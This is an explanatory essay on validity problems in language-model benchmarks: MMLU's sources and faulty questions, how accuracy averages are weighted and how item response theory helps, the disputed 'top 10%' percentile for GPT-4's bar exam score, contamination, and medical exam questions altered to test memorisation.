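MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which became AI researchers' standard example of an accuracy average, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Researchers usually report the result as a single percentage. Bar examiners can trace the subjects on their exam to a survey of what new lawyers do, but MMLU has no such survey behind it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test to measure how much language models had learned from their training text. Developers often use it as a "headline indicator of general knowledge", according to the data description in Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026).

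When MMLU appeared, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. By June 2026 the highest score on LLM Stats' *MMLU* leaderboard was 92.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Models kept improving after that, so GPT-5 probably still led because developers had changed which scores they report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, has a section on a multilingual version of MMLU but none on the original, and gives more space to tests built from professional work. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, Claude Fable 5 reached 91.5% in June 2026, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

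Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks from developers' technical reports and observed that many become saturated quickly. A saturated test could still support a claim about how much the best models know, just as a driving test can show that two people can both drive without showing who drives better. Whether MMLU supports such a claim depends on its questions and on what researchers do with the answers.

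### Where the questions came from

Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for exams such as the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and questions for university courses and readers of Oxford University Press books. About 14,000 of the questions form the test, with at least 100 in every subject. Researchers give a model each question, sometimes after up to five solved examples from the same subject. In the original procedure, they took as the model's answer whichever of the four answer letters it assigned the highest probability.

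Four of the subjects have "professional" in their names. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects for errors. The table gives the number of questions in each of the four professional subjects and the number of faulty questions in each sample.

| Subject | Topics include | Test questions | Faulty, out of 100 checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
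| Professional law | Torts, criminal law, contracts, property, evidence | 1,534 | 18 |
| Professional psychology | Diagnosis, biology and behaviour, lifespan development | 612 | 4 |
| Professional accounting | Auditing, reporting, regulation, valuation | 282 | 6 |
| Professional medicine | Diagnosis, drug treatment, disease prevention | 272 | 1 |

Many of these questions are relevant to professional work, because their writers modelled them on licensing exams. In a law question that Hendrycks and colleagues reproduce, an encyclopaedia salesman ignores a sign warning off salesmen and trespassers, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The test-taker has to decide whether he can recover damages. In a medical question, a patient has low blood calcium after surgery to remove the thyroid gland. The test-taker has to work out that the nearby parathyroid glands have lost their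 blood supply, and then identify the damaged vessel. Both questions describe a situation and ask what follows from it, as Kane advises.

There is much less reason to think the questions are representative. The students collected questions that were freely available, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe no practice analysis for any of the professions. Law has more than five times as many questions as medicine, presumably because more old law questions were available. The law questions also correspond only to the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. MMLU has no counterpart to the exam's essays and simulated legal tasks, so it underrepresents professional knowledge of law even by the bar exam's standard.

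Hendrycks and colleagues mainly wanted to find models' blind spots, and they reported results for each subject. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. It did better in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), although people learn elementary mathematics first. They also found that it could spell out the mnemonic for the order of operations and still get (1 + 1) × 2 wrong. But their abstract also presents the test as a way to evaluate a model's "academic and professional understanding", and the average became the number people quoted.

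### The estimate of expert-level accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, so a score of 92.5% looks better than expert. But the estimate is rough, despite the decimal place. They used the accuracy of people at the 95th percentile of the relevant exam when that figure was available (about 87% for the USMLE), and otherwise made what they call an educated guess. People without special training, whom they recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, averaged 34.5%.

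A 95th percentile describes a candidate's rank among people sitting the exam, many of whom have just spent months revising for it. The pass mark, which is meant to show where someone knows enough for entry-level practice, is presumably lower. Experienced professionals may also score much lower, as the lawyers in Foster's study did.

No one is at the 95th percentile in all 57 subjects, which include law, medicine, accounting and psychology. A model that scores 89.8% has matched an imaginary team of 57 strong exam candidates, each answering only the questions in their own subject. That takes remarkably broad knowledge. But to judge whether the model has professional-level knowledge of medicine, we would want to compare its score on the 272 medical questions with a pass mark, which MMLU doesn't have.

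### Faulty questions and the highest possible score

Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Of all questions, 2.47% are unclear, 0.44% have unclear options, 0.62% have no correct option, 1.54% have more than one, and 1.42% have a wrong answer key. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions checked, including 33 wrong keys. When Gema and colleagues removed the faulty virology questions, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first.

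A test-taker with perfect knowledge would probably score above 93.51%, because they would sometimes guess what an unclear question meant and would have an even chance of picking the expected answer when two options were right. Suppose they correctly answer none of the questions with a wrong answer key, a quarter of those with no correct option, half of those with more than one, and between a quarter and all of the unclear ones. Their expected score is then between 95.2% and 97.3%. GPT-5's 92.5% is therefore about three to five points below what someone with perfect knowledge would score, and a one-point difference between two leading models could come entirely from faulty questions.

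The correction is much larger for law. Of the 18 faulty law questions, 11 had more than one correct answer, five were unclear and two had a wrong key. On the same assumptions, a perfect lawyer would score between about 89% and 93%. A score of 97% on these questions would be higher than legal knowledge should allow, which would suggest that the model had memorised the key. In medicine, where Gema and colleagues found only one fault in 100 questions, errors hardly affect the score.

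These figures for law are uncertain. With a sample of 100 questions, the standard error of an 18% fault rate is nearly four percentage points. The study's authors annotated the questions themselves, checking answers against search results, textbooks and official websites. A panel of bar examiners might disagree with them about which questions have two defensible answers. Still, Kane's account of how examiners write and review questions suggests they would not knowingly accept a test in which one question in ten had this fault.

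Gema and colleagues also found that some models were at least as accurate on the faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones, and suggest the models may have memorised them. In law, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73% to 68% when they left out the faulty questions. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because when two options are correct, the key still lists only one, and a model could choose it through ordinary legal knowledge or a sense of what examiners prefer. Agreement with a plainly wrong key would be much stronger evidence, but only two of the 100 law questions had one.

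In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues tested for memorisation by checking whether GPT-3 scored higher in subjects whose question text it could predict very well. It scored somewhat lower in those subjects, with a correlation of −0.43 when it was given no solved examples, and they concluded that it had not memorised the exact questions. That conclusion does not extend to later models, which developers trained after the questions and answers had been public for years.

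### Three models with the same average

Even if every question were sound, researchers would still have to decide whether averaging the scores makes sense. Suppose model A scores 90% in each of five MMLU subjects, while models B and C each score 98% in four subjects and 58% in the fifth, which is medicine for B and law for C. All three models average 90% across subjects, since (4 × 98 + 58) / 5 = 90. Pooling the questions gives three different results because the subjects have different numbers of questions.

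| Subject | Questions | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 90% | 98% | 58% |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 90% | 58% | 98% |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| **Average by subject** | | **90%** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Average by question** | | **90%** | **94.3%** | **77.3%** |

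A clinic that chose the model with the highest average by question would pick B, which gets two in five professional medicine questions wrong. Averaging by subject would not reveal this weakness either, because it makes the three models look equal.

The choice of weights matters for the full benchmark too. Professional law supplies 10.9% of the questions but is only one of 57 subjects. A model that scored 70% in law and 92% in every other subject would average 91.6% by subject, which is above the estimate of expert-level accuracy, and 89.6% by question, which is just below it. Weighting by question makes a subject's importance depend on how many free questions were available, while weighting by subject gives professional law the same importance as high school geography. A licensing body would get its weights from a practice analysis, but that isn't possible here because no profession uses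 all 57 subjects.

Compensatory scoring is harder to defend for MMLU than for the bar exam. Contracts and torts are both part of a lawyer's work, so one can at least argue that strength in one makes up for some weakness in the other. But knowing accounting doesn't make up for not knowing medicine in any job. Anyone who claims that a model has professional-level knowledge of medicine should therefore report its score in medicine.

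A score in one subject is less precise than the overall average because it depends on fewer questions. If a model gets 90% of the 272 professional medicine questions right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 272), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% range is therefore about 86.4% to 93.6%, which includes 87%, the score of human candidates at the 95th percentile, so the model's three-point lead could be due to chance. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 0.8 points for law's 1,534 questions and about 0.25 for the whole test.

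These calculations assume random sampling, which the students who built MMLU did not use. The real uncertainty about how a model would do on other medical questions is probably greater, but we can't calculate how much greater from the formula.

### Item response theory and MEDIRT

An accuracy average, at least when researchers pool the questions, also gives every question the same weight, even if weak test-takers do as well on it as strong ones. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical approach that testing organisations use for high-stakes exams, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions together. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker of ability *θ* answers a question correctly is

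P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a test-taker's ability is one unit above the difficulty, that chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. One unit below, the chances are 27% and 12%. When *a* is close to zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well, so the answer provides almost no information about ability.

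One might expect a test-taker to get extra credit for answering hard questions. In this model that doesn't happen when everyone answers the same questions. Write *x* = 1 for a right answer and *x* = 0 for a wrong one. In the logarithm of the probability of a whole set of answers, the only term that combines the answers with ability is

*θ* × Σ*ax*.

Once the properties of the questions are known, the estimate of ability therefore depends on the answers only through Σ*ax*, a total in which each right answer is weighted by its question's discrimination. Difficulty does not affect the weights, although it is needed to compare people who took different tests. If all the questions discriminate equally well, IRT ranks test-takers exactly as accuracy does. Otherwise it ranks them by the weighted total, so strength in one area still offsets weakness in another. IRT gives better weights to the questions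 within a subject, but it does not show whether the subjects should be combined.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, avoid that problem with a system called MEDIRT, which fits a separate IRT model to each of 11 medical topics. They used a language model to assign 7,906 questions from three existing medical benchmarks to topics from the content outline for the first part of the USMLE. After a clinician checked the assignments, the researchers drew 100 questions per topic, or 1,100 in all. They selected 100 language models at random from a commercial service, and 71 completed the test.

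Before estimating ability, Luo and colleagues checked whether the questions in each topic measured one thing. They used factor analysis, which identifies a small number of underlying factors that could explain the correlations among answers. They kept a question only if its loading on its topic's main factor was above 0.30, meaning that it shared more than 9% of its variance with that factor. This left 645 of the 1,100 questions. Biostatistics and epidemiology had the most left, 69 of 100, while communication and interpersonal skills had 31.

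This is evidence about the structural aspect of validity, and it counts against simple topic averages. A communication skills score based on all 100 questions would have combined largely unrelated answers. But if communication consists of several different skills, dropping the questions that don't fit the main factor gives a more coherent score for a narrower construct. With only 71 test-takers and 100 questions per topic, the loadings are also imprecise, and some of the rejected questions may be good ones.

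MEDIRT correctly predicted 83.3% of answers in a test that held back both models and questions, compared with 81.2% without the factor analysis. The two figures are for different sets of questions, so part of the improvement may come from removing questions that were hard to predict.

Luo and colleagues also compared their rankings of models with rankings from other medical evaluations. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

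| Other evaluation | Models in common | Agreement with accuracy | Agreement with MEDIRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' preferences on medical queries | 36 | 0.568 | 0.594 |
| Experts' preferences on medical queries | 21 | 0.438 | 0.476 |
| Safety and ethics | 14 | 0.508 | 0.552 |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| Health conversations | 8 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| Mixed medical tasks | 6 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
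| Writing clinical notes | 14 | 0.341 | 0.319 |
| Summarising clinical notes | 14 | −0.297 | −0.275 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that MEDIRT did better than accuracy in four of the first six comparisons and tied in the other two. None of the improvements was individually statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, MEDIRT would do better in all four untied comparisons by chance one time in 16. It did slightly worse than accuracy for writing clinical notes, but they left that comparison out of the count because the correlation was not significant. The evidence that MEDIRT ranks models better than accuracy does is therefore suggestive at best.

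The correlations matter more for what they show about multiple-choice questions in general. A tau of 0.476 means that, ignoring ties, the test and the experts rank about 74% of pairs of models in the same order, where chance would give 50%. This is convergent evidence, though with considerable disagreement, and it is about as strong with simple accuracy as with MEDIRT. Luo and colleagues interpret the negative result for summarising notes as a sign that MEDIRT measures medical reasoning and not general skill with language. With only 14 models, however, the result is compatible with no relationship. Summarising notes is also part of many doctors' work, and the result gives little support for inferring readiness for that work from the exam score.

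Even strong models scored unevenly across topics. GPT-5 led in eight of the 11 topics. Kimi K2, which ranked 12th overall, beat it in communication skills by nearly one standard deviation but was much weaker on the respiratory and renal systems. The communication scores come from only 31 questions, so this lead is less certain than its size suggests.

### Evidence that scores rise together

Defenders of a single average can reply that very uneven profiles are rare, because models that do well in one area tend to do well in others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) provides evidence for this from 4,395 models on a public leaderboard. It used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that tests reasoning and language with problems such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. Across pairs of tasks, the correlation between models'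 rankings averaged 0.64. In a five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together.

Ilić and Gignac, working mostly with MMLU, had found a similar factor and called it artificial general ability. If they are right, an average over many subjects measures something real, and a high score in 56 subjects is a good reason to expect a high score in the 57th. But Kearns argues that the factor, which correlated with the models' number of adjustable values (parameters), is largely a proxy for their size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and scores, the analysis produced two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and a smaller one with 14%, instead of one dominant factor. Including size improved the balance between fit and simplicity. The new statistical model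 also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Size and general ability can both explain why scores rise together, because larger models usually learn more from their training, and learning more about everything is much the same as gaining general ability. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since it accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, and the average correlation between tasks was still 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for size.

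This may give only limited support to a claim about professional knowledge. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.64, the average over 18 tasks would correlate at about 0.79 with performance on the 19th, leaving 38% of the variation on that task unexplained. Some actual correlations were much lower, down to 0.11 for one pair. The tasks were also puzzles, not questions about law or medicine.

The wide range of models also makes these correlations harder to interpret. Among children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Among fifteen-year-olds alone, you could predict very little about vocabulary from height. Similarly, a leaderboard with both small and large models will show strong correlations between tasks even if strength in medicine has little to do with strength in law among the leading models. Kearns's results make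 profiles like B's and C's less likely for a typical model, but a claim about one leading model would still require its subject scores.

### How often benchmark designers supply validity evidence

MMLU is unusually widely used, but many other benchmarks share its gaps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched the proceedings of six leading AI conferences for papers up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the 445 papers that qualified and found that 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. Even a designer's argument that the tasks reflected what users wanted could count as evidence. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 32.4% included a human baseline.

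Many designers chose their questions much as the students who built MMLU did. In 12.3% of the papers, they relied entirely on readily available material, and in another 27.0% they relied on it partly. Only 17.1% of the papers used any random sampling. Reusing existing benchmarks and human exams was also common, at 38.2%, and Bean and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of contamination.

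Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers would have to do a calculation like the one for MMLU's medical questions to tell whether one model had really beaten another. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's exact percentages depend partly on who read the papers.

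## GPT-4's 2023 bar exam result and the "top 10%" claim

The best-known exam score in AI dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam "around the top 10% of test takers", while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. A bar score looks much easier to interpret than an MMLU average because it comes with a pass mark and thousands of human candidates to compare it with. Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam, announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but few exam claims have had such close scrutiny.

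### How GPT-4 took the exam

The study behind the claim is *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* by Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), first released as a draft in March 2023. Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, a company whose legal assistant ran on GPT-4. Katz and colleagues tested GPT-4 on all three parts of the UBE, which takes human candidates 12 hours over two days. Of its 400 points, 200 are for the multiple-choice section (the MBE), 120 for the essays and 80 for the performance tasks.

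The multiple-choice questions came from a full-length practice exam that the NCBE had assembled from past papers and sold. The researchers sent GPT-4 one question at a time and asked it to rank its three best answers. In some runs they also asked for an explanation. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, compared with about 68% for human candidates. It did best in contracts (88.1%) but was below the human average in torts and constitutional law. The 75.7% converts to a scaled score of 157. The best settings would give 158, the figure used in OpenAI's total.

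The essays and performance tasks were from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 each sub-question separately, reworded as a complete sentence, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Human candidates get the whole problem at once and have to divide their time among its parts. Two of the researchers, a law professor and an attorney, agreed on marks out of six by comparing GPT-4's answers with good answers by real candidates, which state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tasks. One of its worst errors was misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property law rule that many law students also get wrong.

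The published points match a simple proportion: 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 for the essays and 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 for the performance tasks. The total is 157 + 84 + 56 = 297, or 298 with the best multiple-choice settings.

### Four comparison groups

The percentile for GPT-4's score of 298 depends on which test-takers it is compared with. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that OpenAI documented its percentiles for most other exams but gave no source for this one. The draft by Katz and colleagues mentions the figure only in a footnote, which refers to a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was from Illinois in February 2019. The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the UBE, but Illinois then had its own similar exam and published percentile charts. In the February 2019 chart, a score of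 300 is at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score in the charts Martínez used was about 264 for February and 282 for July. When Martínez used a July chart instead, the same GPT-4 score dropped to the 68th percentile.

Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, and they score 16 points lower on the MBE than first-timers do. Martínez therefore estimated the scores of first-time candidates alone, assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Their mean on the MBE is 143.8. Martínez took the standard deviation from the NCBE's published distribution of July scores, and the resulting percentiles imply that it is about 17.7. GPT-4's 158 is then

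(158 − 143.8) / 17.7 = 0.80

standard deviations above the mean. About 79% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 79th percentile. Examiners scale the written part to have roughly the same mean and spread as the MBE, so the same calculation works for GPT-4's written score of 140. It is 0.21 standard deviations below the mean, at the 42nd percentile. For the total, Martínez doubled the mean to 287.6 and inferred the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, which put 298 at the 62nd percentile.

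Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 with people who had passed, by removing totals below 270, the most common pass mark, and scores below 135 on either half. About 31% of first-timers are below 135 on the MBE. The share of the remaining candidates whom GPT-4 beat is therefore

(0.789 − 0.310) / (1 − 0.310) = 0.69.

The equivalent figure for the written part is only 0.15.

| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tasks |
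| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the last group, but the main table and the results section give the 45th. The 45th is probably right, because Martínez's conversion table puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile and a score of 290 at the 31st, so 298 should be at about the 45th.

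The most striking figure, the 15th percentile, is also one of the least secure. Removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written part assumes that they all failed, when some would have passed because of their multiple-choice scores. Martínez concedes that this assumption is implausible but expects the errors to balance out. They may not balance out entirely. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.7, the same normal model puts GPT-4's written work at about the 20th percentile of those who passed, which is still far below the top 10%.

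The right comparison group depends on the claim. OpenAI wrote "test takers", and July candidates seem a fair choice for that. For a claim about lawyers, the comparison should be with people who passed. In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez also favours first-time candidates over the February group.

Licensing bodies avoid the problem by reporting who passed rather than percentiles. A score's percentile depends on who else took the exam. The national MBE mean fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026, according to the NCBE announcement in TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*. If the standard deviation was still 17.7, a score of 158 would have risen from the 81st percentile to the 84th, although it represents the same performance. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. The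 exam tests competencies that are necessary but not sufficient for practice, so beating most candidates would not make GPT-4 better than most lawyers.

### The essay marks

GPT-4 also did much better on one half of the exam than the other. Among first-time takers, it was at the 79th percentile on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half. A candidate who scored 149 on each half would have the same total of 298, but would be at about the 62nd percentile on both. Compensatory scoring treats the two results as equal, which is reasonable if the only question is whether to grant a licence. The difference matters for a claim about professional ability because, as Martínez argues, writing essays is closer to lawyers' daily work than answering multiple-choice questions.

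The 140 itself is uncertain. Official graders are trained to apply a detailed marking guide for each question. Before they start, they mark 30 practice essays without knowing who wrote them and compare results until their marking is consistent. Katz and colleagues reported no marking guide or such training, and they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Nobody knows what marks the published good answers had received, so it's hard to say what mark an answer of similar quality deserves. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of smaller models on bar questions, also criticises the lack of a standard marking guide.

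Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process. They say they marked conservatively and that peers who reviewed samples of the answers gave marks at least as high. This is some reassurance, but they called the samples "blinded" in the draft and "selected" in the published version, so it is unclear how independent the check was. Small errors would matter for the percentiles. Martínez calculates that if the written score were 9 points lower, equivalent to about a quarter of a mark out of six, GPT-4 would be at the 24th percentile of first-timers on that part and below the 5th among those who passed.

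Another problem with the conversion to points is that it may understate GPT-4's written score. In a real exam, the scaled value of a 4.2 average depends on how well the other candidates wrote. Under the simple proportion, a candidate always needs an average of 4.3 to reach the first-timers' mean of 143.8. If first-timers in July 2022 averaged less than 4.2, GPT-4's written work was better than average and the 42nd percentile is too low. The written percentiles are therefore much less reliable than the multiple-choice ones.

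### The authors' reply and what survives

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when Martínez released a first draft in May 2023. They told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had damaged students' learning. Even if both points are true, they don't answer the objection that the February chart compares GPT-4 mainly with people who had already failed the exam.

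Their main conclusion, that GPT-4 passed, is much better supported. The highest pass mark among the states that used the exam was 273, and most required 270 or less. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it would have missed 270 only if its written score was below 112. By the researchers' conversion, that is an average mark of less than 3.4 out of 6. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to change the result.

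Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6%. The wording of the prompt mattered more than chance. When the prompt simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, its accuracy fell to 70.9%, a scaled score of about 150. Worked examples and a more careful prompt raised accuracy to 79.5%, a scaled score of about 164. Even the lower score, added to the reported 140, gives a total of 290, which is a comfortable pass. On the reported marks, GPT-4 met the standard that states set for human candidates.

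Casetext co-founder Pablo Arredondo, who co-wrote the study, drew a more modest conclusion than the one in the Illinois Tech announcement. In an interview for Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), he said GPT-4 was good enough to power professional tools but not sufficient on its own for lawyers' use.

### Contamination and the "wrong question"

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked what a model's score on such an exam means, however good it is. They first argued that GPT-4 might have seen some of the exam questions in training. Their best evidence came from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. GPT-4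 was probably recalling solutions at least in part, because its ability to program should not depend on when a problem was published.

OpenAI had checked its exams for contamination. It stripped the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for exact matches. It then reported the lower of the scores with and without the matching questions. It found no matches for the bar exam.

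Narayanan and Kapoor call this method brittle because it can miss a question whose names and numbers have changed. If the training data contain an altered copy in which only a fifth of the possible 50-character strings survive intact, the probability that all three random strings miss it is about 0.8³, or 51%. If half of them survive, it is still 12.5%. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* also notes that outsiders cannot confirm the result because OpenAI has not released the training data.

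Only part of the bar exam that GPT-4 took was new. Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed the researchers used a new exam, and so treated it as a likely exception to their concern about contamination. The essays and performance tasks dated from ten months after the main cutoff for GPT-4's training data, so the model is unlikely to have seen them, although OpenAI says the data included a small amount of later material. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams. They were behind a paywall, but copies or close variants could have circulated for years. Contamination is therefore more plausible for the multiple-choice half, on which GPT-4 did better. The higher score isn't proof of contamination, however, since choosing an answer may be easier for a model than writing an essay.

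The performance tasks are the best evidence that memorisation doesn't fully explain GPT-4's score. Each task supplies the law of an invented state, which may contradict real law, and candidates must work only from the documents provided. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to do worse on these tasks than on the essays, but they gave it the same average on both. However, there were only two tasks, and the researchers marked the answers themselves.

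The second objection would apply even if no exam questions had leaked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work. A model trained on thousands of similar questions may need only shallow reasoning to answer another one, and that reasoning may be of little use when a client asks about a new technology or a recent court ruling. They add that bar exams overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They would rather study how professionals do their jobs with AI tools, and they think it is the wrong question to ask how a bot compares with a professional on such a test.

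This argument is strong against inferring from the score that GPT-4 could do legal work, but weaker against the claim that GPT-4 knew much of the law on the exam. A test-taker needs some grasp of the hearsay rule to answer an unfamiliar question about it, even a typical one.

### Later models and unseen exams

LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard lists only GPT-4, with a score of 0.900. That number is the disputed percentile. GPT-4's exam score would be 0.745 as a share of the available points. Evidence about later models comes mostly from other exams.

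Law professors at the University of Maryland have run the cleanest test for contamination. They give models the final exams from that spring's courses and grade the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had received grades from B+ down to D. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 got three A+s, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). A year later, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. In the abstract quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), the professors called this performance good but "far short of superhuman", and possibly slightly worse than o3's. With eight exams a year and grades already near the top of the scale, we can learn little from a small difference between the two models.

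The models cannot have memorised the answers unless the professors reuse old questions, so these results largely rule out leaked papers as the only explanation for high marks on law exams. The second objection still applies, because a law school final differs from a client's problem as much as a bar essay does.

On bar exams abroad, later models have done well on multiple choice and less consistently in writing. In India, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on all four objective legal exams studied in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025). *TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models reached the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, came close to the average admitted candidate's score, but none passed the separate exam for judges and prosecutors.

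The Taiwanese results also show unevenness like GPT-4's, but more pronounced. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B were less than three percentage points apart on multiple choice, yet Qwen3 scored more than twice as high on the open-ended questions. Anyone who had seen only the multiple-choice scores would have thought the two about equally good at law. However, other language models marked the written answers, and *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish legal exam, concludes that human examiners are still essential where marks depend on the quality of legal argument.

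## Altered medical exam questions: how models reach their answers

When a medical graduate picks the right diagnosis on a licensing exam, examiners assume that the graduate read the case and applied medical knowledge to it. Researchers can test that assumption for a language model by changing the question without changing its medical content. A model that answered from medical knowledge should still be right, while one that recognised the question or used a clue in the options may not be. Messick wanted this kind of evidence about response processes.

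Much of this work uses MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) describes its main English-language set as 12,723 four-option questions from the USMLE, most of which present a patient's case. Researchers normally test models on 1,273 of them. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus each scored 94.7%, compared with a human pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%.

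### One question in five versions

A short question reproduced in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) shows how the alterations work. It comes from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The question asks which artery in Kiesselbach's plexus, the network of vessels inside the nose where most nosebleeds start, is not a branch of the external carotid artery. The options are the anterior ethmoidal artery, the septal branch of the superior labial artery, the sphenopalatine artery and the greater palatine artery. The answer is the anterior ethmoidal, whose blood comes from the internal carotid.

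| Version | What the test-taker sees | Ways to be right without the anatomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The question and four arteries | Remembering the question, a clue in the options, guessing |
| Options shuffled | The same arteries in a new order | The same, except remembering only the letter |
| Right option replaced | The question, the other three arteries and "None of the other answers" | A habit of choosing "none", guessing |
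| Options withheld | The question, reworded to make sense alone | Remembering the question and its answer |
| Question removed | The four arteries | A clue in the options, guessing |

Shuffling is the mildest alteration because it doesn't change the task. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight models using questions from four medical benchmarks (the published version added a fifth). They took samples of 100 questions that the models had originally answered correctly and measured how often the answers stayed right. The five larger models were largely consistent, but the three smaller ones often were not, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the smaller models had memorised answers.

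The smaller models did better when the researchers supplied the right answer and asked whether it was true. Wen and colleagues conclude that these models had the knowledge but didn't always apply it. That may be so, but a true-or-false question is also easier to guess. The shuffling result makes it unlikely that the larger models had simply learned which letter to mark.

### Replacing the right answer

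Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a more demanding change by replacing the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the test used the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and altered versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

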